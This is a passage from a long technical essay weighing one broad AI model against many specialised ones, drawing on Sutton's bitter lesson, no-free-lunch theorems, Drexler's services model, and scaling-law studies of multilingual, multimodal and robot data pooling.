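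Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much training beforehand as they want, and that the big disagreement is about letting the model stop learning afterwards. By that standard, a model that read the internet first and then kept learning would be acceptable, and both Patel and Sutton could claim it as a success. Sutton's forecast for artificial general intelligence gives no date that would settle the matter sooner. He said in a July 2026 talk that it might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, as 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

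### The source of the breadth

A transformer trained to predict the moves in a large collection of chess games is a narrow model. The same network trained in the same way on web pages can discuss chess, tax and French poetry. The method and the compute could be identical in both cases, so the difference in breadth has to come from the data. Silver and Sutton also attribute the breadth of language models to their data, as does Ng.

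The success of language models is weak evidence that the bitter lesson itself favours breadth. The lesson helps to explain why a network could absorb so much text, but the text covered so many subjects because people had already written about them for their own reasons.

Anyone who cites both Sutton and language models in support of a single broad model also has a consistency problem. If human text is just data, the models are a success for the lesson, but their breadth comes from the choice of data. If it is built-in knowledge, as Sutton now tends to think, their breadth comes from something that will lose its value, according to the lesson.

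A supporter of broad models can reply that broad text is still the best known starting point, because training on it lets a model reach rewards in so many fields. This is true, and it may be the best argument for breadth in this debate. But a model trained on broad text can still be specialised afterwards. A company could take a model trained on the whole web, fine-tune it for tax returns and use it for nothing else.

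Breadth could also come from experience. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis that a single reward may be enough to produce broad intelligence, since even a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. An agent that had to keep a shop profitable would need arithmetic, some knowledge of people and probably several languages, while one that had to win at Go would only need to play Go. Both can use the same learning method, and their breadth again depends on what they encounter.

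### One design and many minds

Patel asked Sutton, on behalf of the philosopher Toby Ord, whether MuZero's need for a separate network for each game meant that reinforcement learning could only learn one thing at a time. Sutton answered that "the idea is totally general", and that DeepMind had not set out to build one agent for all the games. He compared an agent to a person, who lives in one world and may encounter both chess and Atari games there as different situations, without needing a separate mind for each.

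Any support this gives to a single broad model depends on how much of the world one agent can learn. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is massively more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. Whatever an agent learns is therefore a rough approximation, and it does best to fit that approximation to the part of the world it encounters. Sutton thinks people become useful in a job in this way, by learning about particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught them in advance. He told Patel that the dream behind large language models is to teach the agent everything beforehand, which he doesn't believe can be done.

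Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked Sutton whether he imagined a single mind with a single set of weights. Sutton said there would be "a single design" but many minds, and Javed added that they would know different things because they had different experiences. Sutton thus expects generality mostly in the design. Each agent would be broader than a chess program because it would encounter many kinds of situation, but it would still know its own surroundings far better than anyone else's. In the July talk, Sutton said the agent should also set its own subproblems, so people would no longer have to divide its world into tasks.

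Sutton expects people to copy trained agents instead of teaching each one from scratch, so many minds could share a large stock of knowledge. He is less sure that they could pool what they learn afterwards. He told Patel that an agent might send a copy of itself to study Indonesia or a new game, and then find that the copy had changed too much to merge back in, or that what it had learned damaged the original. If merging turned out to be easy, many minds could become something close to one broad model, but Sutton said he didn't know whether it would be.

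## The argument that narrow systems will remain but be learned

Many minds with one design, as Sutton imagines them, would leave room for specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues make a more direct case for narrow learned systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every AI system has finite energy, memory and time.
2. A learning system does well on a problem only if its assumptions fit that problem.
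3. A system that puts its resources into one task can therefore gain more on it than a system that also has to cover unrelated tasks.
4. Competition rewards whichever system is better matched to the task, so specialists survive.

More compute makes domain knowledge less useful, but it doesn't obviously weaken any of these steps.

Goldfeder and colleagues support the fourth step with examples from biology and economics. A generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, and firms that perform too poorly disappear. But customers don't always pay for the best performance. Phone cameras replaced most cheap cameras, although a good separate camera takes better pictures. This step is more convincing for science and medicine, where Goldfeder and colleagues most want specialists, than for everyday writing or translation.

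### The no-free-lunch theorem

The second step rests on a proof in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. If an algorithm beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search on the rest.

A small example shows why. Three plots lie in a row, each with or without water underneath, and a driller can afford two wells. Two programs choose where to drill, and both start with plot 1. Program A assumes that neighbouring plots are alike, so it tries plot 2 if the first well has water and plot 3 if it is dry. Program B does the reverse, trying plot 3 if the first well has water and plot 2 if it is dry. The table gives each program's number of successful wells for every arrangement of water.

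| Plots with water | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| 3 only | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

No rule for placing the second well can beat another, because plots 2 and 3 each have water in exactly half of the remaining arrangements, whether or not the first well hits water.

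The programs differ once some arrangements are more likely than others. In the first six rows, the wet ground and the dry ground each form a single stretch, and Program A wins by 7 to 5. In the last two rows Program B wins by 3 to 1. Wolpert and Macready express this as a sum over problems. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$, and $s_a(f)$ is the score of algorithm $a$ on it, the algorithm's average score is

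$$\sum_f P(f)\,s_a(f).$$

An algorithm does well if it scores highly on the problems it is likely to face. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that performance depends on how well the algorithm fits the problem.

It doesn't follow that each task needs its own model. Suppose water follows the first pattern in one valley and the second pattern in another. A single program that checks which valley it is in, then applies rule A or rule B, matches the better specialist in each. It does worse in valleys with other patterns, but such valleys may not exist.

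*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the theorem with a curve of each classifier's performance across all possible problems, with the same area under every curve. A general-purpose system can still do well on every task people care about, because those tasks are a minute fraction of all possible ones and its poor performance can fall on problems that nobody will ever meet.

The theorem would also count against specialists. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simple counting proof of a related version for learning from examples. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers to each, and a learner has seen the answers for $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ rules still fit everything it has seen, and for any new input exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible answer. If all rules are equally likely,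 the learner can only guess. This holds for a program trained only on proteins as much as for one trained on everything. Anyone who trusts the protein program's predictions has already assumed that some rules are more likely than others.

### Structure that real problems share

Real problems are far from a random sample of possible ones. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all methods tie on average across a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling the values within any problem in the set must produce a problem that is also in the set. In the drilling example, if water under plots 1 and 2 is possible, then water under plots 1 and 3 must be possible too. They point out that the kinds of problem people face are unlikely to meet this condition.

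In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose that real problems share a particular structure, which is that their data have low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Random data almost never do. The chance that a random string can be compressed into a program at least 21 bits shorter is at most about one in a million. Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets compress well, and argue that neural networks also favour simple patterns.

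To test how far this preference extends, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted well even though they are built to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, which had no meaning in these images. The researchers conclude that in debates about how to build models "the no free lunch theorems should play no part".

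Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already answered part of this objection. He uses the average over all problems as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that the world is like that. He also argues that knowing that real problems have some structure isn't enough to choose an algorithm, because one has to know which structure. The drilling example bears him out. Let $p$ be the probability that the ground matches one of the first six rows, with those six equally likely among themselves and the last two likewise. Program A leads by an average of 1/3 of a well in the first group and trails by 1 in the second, so its overall lead is

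$$\frac{p}{3} - (1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is more than 3/4. A driller who knew only that the arrangements were not equally likely would have no reason to prefer either program.

But Goldblum and colleagues do name a structure, and they offer evidence for it. A preference for simple patterns is an assumption, as Wolpert would say, but a learner that makes it can work across many fields if it holds in all of them. Wolpert's theorem is therefore not a general argument for specialists.

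Goldblum and colleagues' argument also falls short of what the broad-model claim requires. They argue for "a single model class", meaning one kind of learner rather than one set of weights. In one experiment they combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on a big dataset. By favouring the small network unless the data justified the large one, they got good results on both kinds of dataset, but they still had to train separately on each dataset. This supports general methods, but a company could use the same method to train a thousand narrow models.

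*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites a result closer to the broad-model claim. A language model trained on text could forecast series of numbers, without further training, about as well as models built and trained for forecasting. One set of weights carried over to an unfamiliar kind of data, but this doesn't establish that the model would match the best specialists on other tasks.

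### What generality costs

Ebtekar and colleagues' paper helps put a price on being general. Suppose there are 1,000 specialist predictors, and a general predictor doesn't know which of them suits the data. It can average their predictions, starting with equal weights and shifting weight towards those that turn out to be right. Measure each predictor's loss in bits, where giving the correct outcome a probability of one half costs one bit. If a specialist starts with weight $w$, the general predictor's total loss exceeds that specialist's by at most

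$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

This is about 10 bits with 1,000 specialists and about 20 with a million. The limit applies to the whole run, so over a million predictions the extra loss from not knowing the right specialist in advance is negligible.

But the general predictor has to run all 1,000 specialists, which takes about 1,000 times as much compute as running one. Ebtekar and colleagues mainly study the extreme case, Solomonoff induction, in which a predictor averages over every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can do this, but in theory, if the predictor is also given all the information people already have, another predictor can beat it by more than a constant only if its code contains further information about the data.

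Real learners can't rely on this guarantee. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every method a computer can run needs restrictive assumptions, and that researchers should examine those assumptions instead of appealing to a universal ideal. It also points out that any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal if the programming language is chosen to suit it, so describing a neural network as an approximation explains little.

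If generality is a major disadvantage only when compute is limited, the case for specialists has to rest on that limit. The no-free-lunch theorem can't support that argument, because Wolpert and Macready count the possible solutions an algorithm tries and ignore its running time and hardware. Goldfeder and colleagues present finite energy as another way to frame the theorem, but it is a separate argument, and a better one for this debate.

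### The fixed-budget objection

In their version, a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This is a sound objection to definitions of artificial general intelligence that include anything computable. They make a similar point that planning can become intractable in the worst case unless an agent restricts the situations it has to handle. But nobody needs a model that performs infinitely many tasks or plans well in every possible world. The broad model that companies hope to sell has to cover a long but finite list of tasks, many of which overlap.

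Another objection is that an argument from finite energy seems to treat compute as fixed, which Sutton warned against in his essay. If budgets keep growing, a broad model will eventually have as much compute for each task as a specialist has today.

The specialist's budget can grow too, so whether the gap closes depends on how scores respond to compute. If a task has a maximum score, both systems approach it and the difference shrinks, as in the earlier invented example of chess, protein structure and translation. If there is no maximum, the gap can last. Suppose every doubling of compute adds 50 points to a system's strength, and a broad model divides its compute equally among 1,000 unrelated tasks. A specialist with the same total budget is ahead by about ten doublings, or 500 points, and keeps that lead as both budgets grow. If compute doubled every 1.7 years, the recent rate for chip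 performance per dollar, the broad model would take about 17 years to reach the specialist's present level.

Sutton also warned researchers against making up for limited compute by adding human knowledge. A team that spends all its compute on proteins does not have to do this.

The weak point in the specialist's defence is the assumption of equal budgets. A company might well spend 1,000 times as much on a model with 1,000 uses as anyone would on a model with one use, in which case the 500-point gap would disappear. Few investors would fund a frontier-sized model that only drafted leases. The third step in Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is therefore most plausible for tasks that can attract very large budgets on their own and make use of the compute.

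The argument also depends on how unrelated the tasks are. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but warn of negative transfer when the tasks compete for capacity. A model that has learned to read for legal work doesn't have to learn to read again for medicine.

### Whether internal routing concedes the point

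The two-valley drilling program specialises internally, which is the exception that Goldfeder and colleagues allow for broad models.

The exception weakens the case for narrow systems considerably. If routing lets one set of weights match the specialists, the broad-model claim is true, however the weights are organised. Goldfeder and colleagues would still be right that specialisation explains the performance, but their point would be advice on designing broad models rather than a reason to expect narrow ones.

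Their conclusion is more restrictive than the passage with the exception. In the conclusion, they write that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is highly unlikely to *exceed* either specialist, and that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". A routed model that only matched both specialists would be consistent with the forecast but contradict the recommendation, since there would be little reason to maintain two systems.

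Routing reduces the computation in a mixture-of-experts model, but the model still has to store all its weights, and somebody still has to pay to train them. A laboratory that only wants protein structures has no use for weights used for laundry. So there is still a case for narrow models based on price and convenience, even if they are no better in quality.

### Hassabis, LeCun and the meaning of "general"

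A public dispute in December 2025 was partly about the same issue. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence only seems general to us. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system needs some specialisation around what it is learning, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models come close to this.

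Goldfeder and colleagues respond that even if brains have this ability in principle, limits on memory, time and attention mean they handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is describing what an architecture could learn, which is closer to the generality of a method than to the range of tasks that one trained model performs. For example, a brain that could have learned either chess or surgery to a very high standard may not have time to learn both.

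Goldfeder and colleagues' goal is general in much the same sense. They want AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and that can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns new skills. They also think that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, which a system could learn from unlabelled data. Their preferred future may therefore start with broad training and then branch into specialist models, rather than train a separate model from scratch for each task. Their disagreement with supporters of broad models would then be about how far, and how often, to branch.

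### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler worked out a version of this future in January 2019, two months before Sutton's essay. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, centres on "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Such a system might translate a document or design an aircraft part.

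Developing a new service is itself a service. Suppose a city wants a program that finds rust in photographs of bridges. One system interprets the request and asks what counts as serious rust. Others propose a design, train the program, test it, and later use inspectors' reports to improve it. The finished program can only find rust, but as AI takes over more of these development steps, the systems together become able to supply almost any service on demand. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that the C in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) "does the work of the G in AGI".

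Drexler fully accepts general methods in his model. He writes that even a fully general learning algorithm would only make it possible to learn any given skill, and that limits on time, information and resources rule out competence at everything. He also separates learning from use. Developers can pool the experience of a whole fleet of self-driving cars, train one improved driving system centrally, and send out copies that don't contain the training process. The generality lies in the capacity to develop systems, so a single general model isn't necessary.

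Automated development would also lead to more narrow models by making them cheaper to build. Suppose a broad model costs 1 cent per use, and a narrow model that does one job equally well costs 0.1 cents per use but $90,000 to build. The narrow model pays for itself after 10 million uses. If AI cuts the cost of building it to $900, it pays for itself after 100,000 uses, so a narrow model is worth building for many more jobs. The effect could reverse if broad models became cheaper to run. If the broad model cost 0.2 cents per use, the $900 model would need 900,000 uses to pay for itself.

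Automating the choice of a design for each service looks feasible. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a developer tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 examples and picked the best, there would be an over 99% chance that the chosen model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind was within 3.4 percentage points of its test result.

Drexler's favourite example, translation, is awkward for his argument. He argues that a translator could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering while still only translating. This usefully distinguishes broad knowledge from a broad range of tasks. But once a developer has paid to train one model with all that knowledge, letting it answer questions about chemistry costs little extra. Large language models developed this way. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler writes that his abstract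 model fits present reality "quite well", though language models have diverged far from anything he anticipated.

The system that develops services may also have to be broad, because it needs to understand something about bridge inspection, translation and chemistry to interpret requests from people in those fields. There might then be one broad model that develops many narrow products, a result that fits neither the prediction of a single model nor the prediction of many.

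Critics have also objected that some customers want an agent with an open-ended goal. Somebody who wants more money would value a system that looks for any way to earn it, with little supervision, and a catalogue of bounded services doesn't offer that. This is a good objection to Drexler's claim that general agents would add little value. It is a weaker argument for general models, because such an agent could hire narrow services for most of the work, as a business owner does.

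A more serious difficulty is that the bitter lesson also applies to how people divide work between systems. Drexler expects developers to divide large jobs into smaller services, as software engineers divide programs into modules, and Goldfeder and colleagues want to combine specialists into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". If people choose the divisions, they build in their own ideas about how the job works. Speech recognition was once divided in this way, but networks that go directly from audio to text eventually replaced the divided systems. AI systems could also learn where to divide the work, but if they learned the services and the divisions together, the result would be hard to distinguish from one broad model with internal routing.

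## When training on many tasks beats training on one

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system gains more by concentrating on one task than by also covering unrelated ones. But data from related tasks can make up for a shortage of data on the task itself. Whether adding other tasks helps depends on how much data the main task has, how useful the other data are, how much of the model's capacity the other tasks take up, and the cost. Researchers have measured these factors mainly for languages, images, sound and robots.

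### Model size and data

Most of this work starts from the formula that describes how a shortage of text limits language models. It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the language model Chinchilla:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

As before, the loss is the model's average error, $N$ is the number of weights (also called parameters), $D$ is the amount of training data in tokens, $E$ is the error that no model can remove, and $A$ and $B$ are positive constants. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. The exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

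DeepMind estimated $b$ at 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula and got 0.37. If $b$ is 0.3, doubling the data cuts the third term by about 19%.

A task that shares a model with other tasks may gain in the third term and lose in the second. Suppose the other tasks supply $D'$ examples, each worth $w$ of the task's own examples, and leave the task with the use of a fraction $f$ of the parameters. Its loss is then

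$$E + \frac{A}{(fN)^a} + \frac{B}{(D + wD')^b}.$$

Pooling helps if the data term falls by more than the capacity term rises.

### A worked illustration

In this illustration, whose numbers are mostly invented, a task has 10⁸ examples of its own, and other tasks supply another 10¹², each worth a thousandth as much. The outside data are then worth 10⁹ of the task's own examples, so the effective data grow elevenfold, from 10⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁹. If the exponent $b$ is 0.3, the data term falls to 11⁻⁰·³ ≈ 0.49 of its former size.

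If $a$ is 0.34 and $f$ is 0.66, the capacity term rises by 15%. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) estimates this value of $f$ for text that makes up a tenth of a model's training data. If the task started with a capacity term of 0.1 and a data term of 0.4, pooling is clearly worthwhile.

Now suppose the task can generate its own data, as self-play does in games, and has produced 10¹³ examples. The outside data increase the total by only 0.01% and reduce the data term by about 0.003%, while the capacity penalty is unchanged.

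| The task's own data | Training | Capacity term | Data term | Loss above $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ examples | Alone | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 10⁸ examples | Pooled | 0.115 | 0.195 | 0.310 |
| 10¹³ examples | Alone | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.113 |
| 10¹³ examples | Pooled | 0.115 | 0.013 | 0.128 |

The broad model could catch up in the second case if its developers made it about one and a half times as large. They would spend more on the larger model and still gain nothing useful from the outside data.

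In the first case, the pooled model trains on about 10,000 times as many examples, which takes about 10,000 times as much compute at the same model size. The narrow model can't use that much compute well, because it would have to repeat its own examples. A few repeats work well for text, but repeats lose value faster for images and sound. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over image data is worth 63% of a pass over new data, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. In the first case, then, broad data let a model make good use of more compute than it could with the task's data alone, but this isn't true in the second case.

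### What outside data are worth

The value of $w$ is the hardest part to guess. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured something close to it for the programming language Python. They trained some models on Python from scratch. They first trained others on ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and other programming languages, and then fine-tuned them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. For models that started with text, it followed

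$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,0.18}\,N^{\,0.38},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions), and $k$ is about 19,000.

With transfer, a model with 40 million parameters and only 300,000 characters of Python performed as if it had about a thousand times as much Python. According to the formula, a model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much transferred data ($D_T$) from the same text. Ten times as much Python raises $D_T$ by only half, so $D_T$ shrinks relative to the task's own data. Transfer is therefore most valuable to large models with little task data.

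The formula holds only while task data are scarce. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than when first trained on text. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", because the earlier training seemed to leave the weights less able to adapt. More Python did not solve the problem for the small models. Larger models may not have this problem, and better settings might have fixed it, but the team did not test that.

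*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar crossover in models with 2 billion parameters. It compared models trained from scratch on one language with multilingual models trained further on that language. The multilingual models were better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The paper does not establish the cause and warns that a different starting model would move the crossover. The result still suggests that starting from a broadly trained model is mainly a substitute for data and compute that a well-funded developer of a specialist model could have.

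These experiments also support broad training more than they support broad models. Hernandez and colleagues trained their best small-data models on a wide range of text, but then fine-tuned them for Python and tested them only on Python.

My illustration, as opposed to their data, would be too generous to outside data if $w$ fell as the outside data grew.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a quantity called the transfer gap to describe how much a task could gain from pre-training on unlimited outside data. If that maximum gain is small, someone has to collect examples of the task, because no amount of general text will replace them.

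### One model for many languages

The first large test was in translation. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) described a single model that translated 102 languages into and out of English. Its training data contained 25 billion sentence pairs, ranging from almost 2 billion for some languages to tens of thousands for others. The paper compared this model, which had about 400 million parameters, with separate models for each language and direction, most of which had about 375 million. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

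| Model | 25 languages with most data | 52 in the middle | 25 with least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | |
| Separate models | 37.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 |
| One model, both directions | 33.9 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| One model, into English only | 36.6 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| **Out of English** | | | |
| Separate models | 29.3 | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| One model, both directions | 28.0 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| One model, out of English only | 28.8 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
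| Larger model, both directions | 29.5 | 17.7 | 12.5 |

Training on many languages together helped those with little data but hurt those with a lot, as the formula predicts. The gain was much larger for translation into English, where every language pair gives the model more practice at writing English.

The models that translated in only one direction beat the model that translated in both, in all six comparisons. Each one-way model already covered 102 tasks, and adding another 102 made the results worse. The best amount of breadth may therefore lie between one task and all of them. Limited capacity explains part of this. When the researchers kept the model's size fixed and went from 10 languages to 25, 50 and 102, the scores for the original ten fell. A deeper model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the separate models at translating out of English in all three groups.

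In that last comparison, the broad model had the advantage of being more than three times as large as each of its rivals. But it was far smaller than the full set of them, since 204 separate models of 375 million parameters each would have about 77 billion in total.

The developers also had to decide which languages to favour. When they drew training examples in proportion to the data available, the model scored 28.6 translating out of English into the languages with the most data and 6.2 into those with the least. When they drew almost equally from every language, the scores were 27.2 and 12.9. The choice of when to stop training can also favour some languages over others. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes another model for 102 languages, which reached 38.1 BLEU from German into English at the best point in training for that pair, but only 35.1 at the best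 point for the whole mixture of languages.

Longpre and colleagues also studied this, using 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters that predicted text instead of translating it. Their formula replaces $D$ with the language's own data plus a weighted amount of data from other languages, much like $D + wD'$ above. It explained 98% of the variation in loss across multilingual runs, compared with 70% for a version that counted only the language's own data.

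They also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others, based on measurements of 80 pairs. On their scale, zero means the second language neither helps nor hurts. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so the typical pair interfered, though related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. Transfer also often went one way. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return.

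To see what a wider range of languages costs, Longpre and colleagues fitted

$$\text{loss} = E + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^a} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^b},$$

where $K$ is the number of languages and $D$ is now the amount of data for each one. The positive exponent means that more languages need a larger model, and the negative one means that each language needs slightly less data of its own. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much data in total. Together these take about 3.8 times as much compute.

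Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original compute to train, so merging them saves only about 4%. The merged model is also 1.4 times as large, so in an ordinary network, where every parameter is used for every token, each query would take about 40% more compute. There is positive transfer here, but too little to make one big model clearly the better choice.

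### Text, images and sound

Languages at least share a purpose and much of their subject matter. Different kinds of data, or modalities, have less in common. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and molecules. They trained some models on one kind and others on equal amounts of two. For kinds $i$ and $j$, they described the joint model's loss as

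$$\frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{a_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i + D_j)^{b_{ij}}}.$$

$L_i$ and $L_j$ are the losses of separate models of the same size. $C_{ij}$ is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms measure how much they compete. Competition shrinks as the model and the data grow, while $C_{ij}$ stays the same. At some scale the help becomes larger than the competition, and Aghajanyan and colleagues call this point the competition barrier. For speech and text, they predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, which crossed the barrier.

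This is a good result for broad models because it was predicted. But it concerns only one pair, and under the formula such a crossing must occur whenever $C_{ij}$ is positive. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the barrier exists because the formula treats the benefit as a constant.

Khandelwal and colleagues used a different formula in October 2026 and got less encouraging results. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, on text, images and sound. Their formula separates the two effects of sharing. If a modality makes up a share $h$ of the training data, and the other modalities make up shares $h_k$, its effective parameters and data are

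$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{c(1-h)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\sum_k v_k h_k}.$$

A negative $c$ means that the other data take up capacity, and a negative $v_k$ means that modality $k$ makes the task's own data less useful. The estimates of $c$ were −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for sound. A modality with a tenth of the training data therefore has the equivalent of 66% of the parameters for text, 47% for images and 19% for sound. Text and images interfered with each other's learning, and images interfered even more with sound. Sound had no reliable effect on text or images.

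Joint training mainly hurts the modality with less data. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens. The images cancel out the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens, or only 5% of the text. By the same formula, the model performs on images as if it had 46% of its parameters and 59% of the image data. A company that mostly wants a language model can therefore add images with little loss, but one that mostly wants an image model has reason to hesitate before adding ten times as much text.

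This is the opposite of what happened in translation, where the languages with little data gained most. Even when a task has little data, pooling is worthwhile only if the outside data are relevant, and relevance can vary within what looks like a single task. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated image understanding from image generation in their results, they found that text improved understanding but hurt generation.

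They also checked how the models routed tokens, and found no separate groups of experts for text, images and sound. Under Goldfeder and colleagues' exception, a broad model could match specialists by specialising internally. These models had sub-networks that could have been reserved for each modality, but training did not divide them that way, and the modalities still competed.

The two formulas give different predictions for very large models. Under Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula, a joint model eventually beats separate ones by $C_{ij}$. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, a modality subject to both kinds of interference never does better in a joint model than alone with the same data, although the gap shrinks towards zero as the model and data grow. The broad-model claim depends on which formula is right, and each fits its own experiments reasonably well. Khandelwal and colleagues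 tested theirs on three further runs, the largest with 12.6 billion parameters, and eight of nine predictions came within 2.6% of the observed loss.

Neither formula is a safe guide to models many times larger than those it was fitted to. Both build on the Chinchilla formula, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap grows between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts.

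### Pooled robot data

Robots are a promising case for pooling data because their data are scarce and expensive. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot. It trained two existing designs, RT-1 and the much larger RT-2, on data from nine robot arms.

Each model received camera images and a written instruction, and produced seven numbers that controlled the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand. The researchers did little to reconcile the different robots and did not align their coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could move two robots differently.

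Where a laboratory had little data, the smaller model trained on pooled data usually beat the method that the laboratory had developed for its own robot. Where a laboratory had a lot of data, only the larger pooled model beat the smaller model's design trained on that robot alone. This fits the pattern in translation, where sharing helped tasks with little data and extra capacity removed most of the loss in performance on the others.

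Engineers still have to do some work to run a shared model on each new robot. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work across 21 systems and groups of methods. Engineers might have to match the model's outputs to the robot's controls, or adjust how firmly it grips. Domae and colleagues did not classify safe stopping and recovery from failure as the main remaining work for any of the 21. They take this as a sign that researchers have neglected the problem, not that they have solved it. They also point out that two systems with the same success rate can require very different amounts of work. Comparing success rates alone would therefore understate the work a shared model requires.

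### Price per query and the cost of development

Even when a broad model is no better at a task, it may be cheaper to provide, because the cost of developing it is spread over many uses. But a narrow model can be smaller, which makes each query cheaper.

Training an ordinary network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and running it takes about $2N$ operations per token. Running the model therefore uses more compute than training it once it has processed more than about $3D$ tokens, three times the number it trained on. If a model is rarely used, most of the compute goes into development, which favours sharing one model across many tasks. Heavy use shifts most of the compute to answering queries, which favours the smallest model that can do the job.

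DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%, and cost less to run. DeepMind's results suggest about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more data than that because they expect to save money when the models answer queries.

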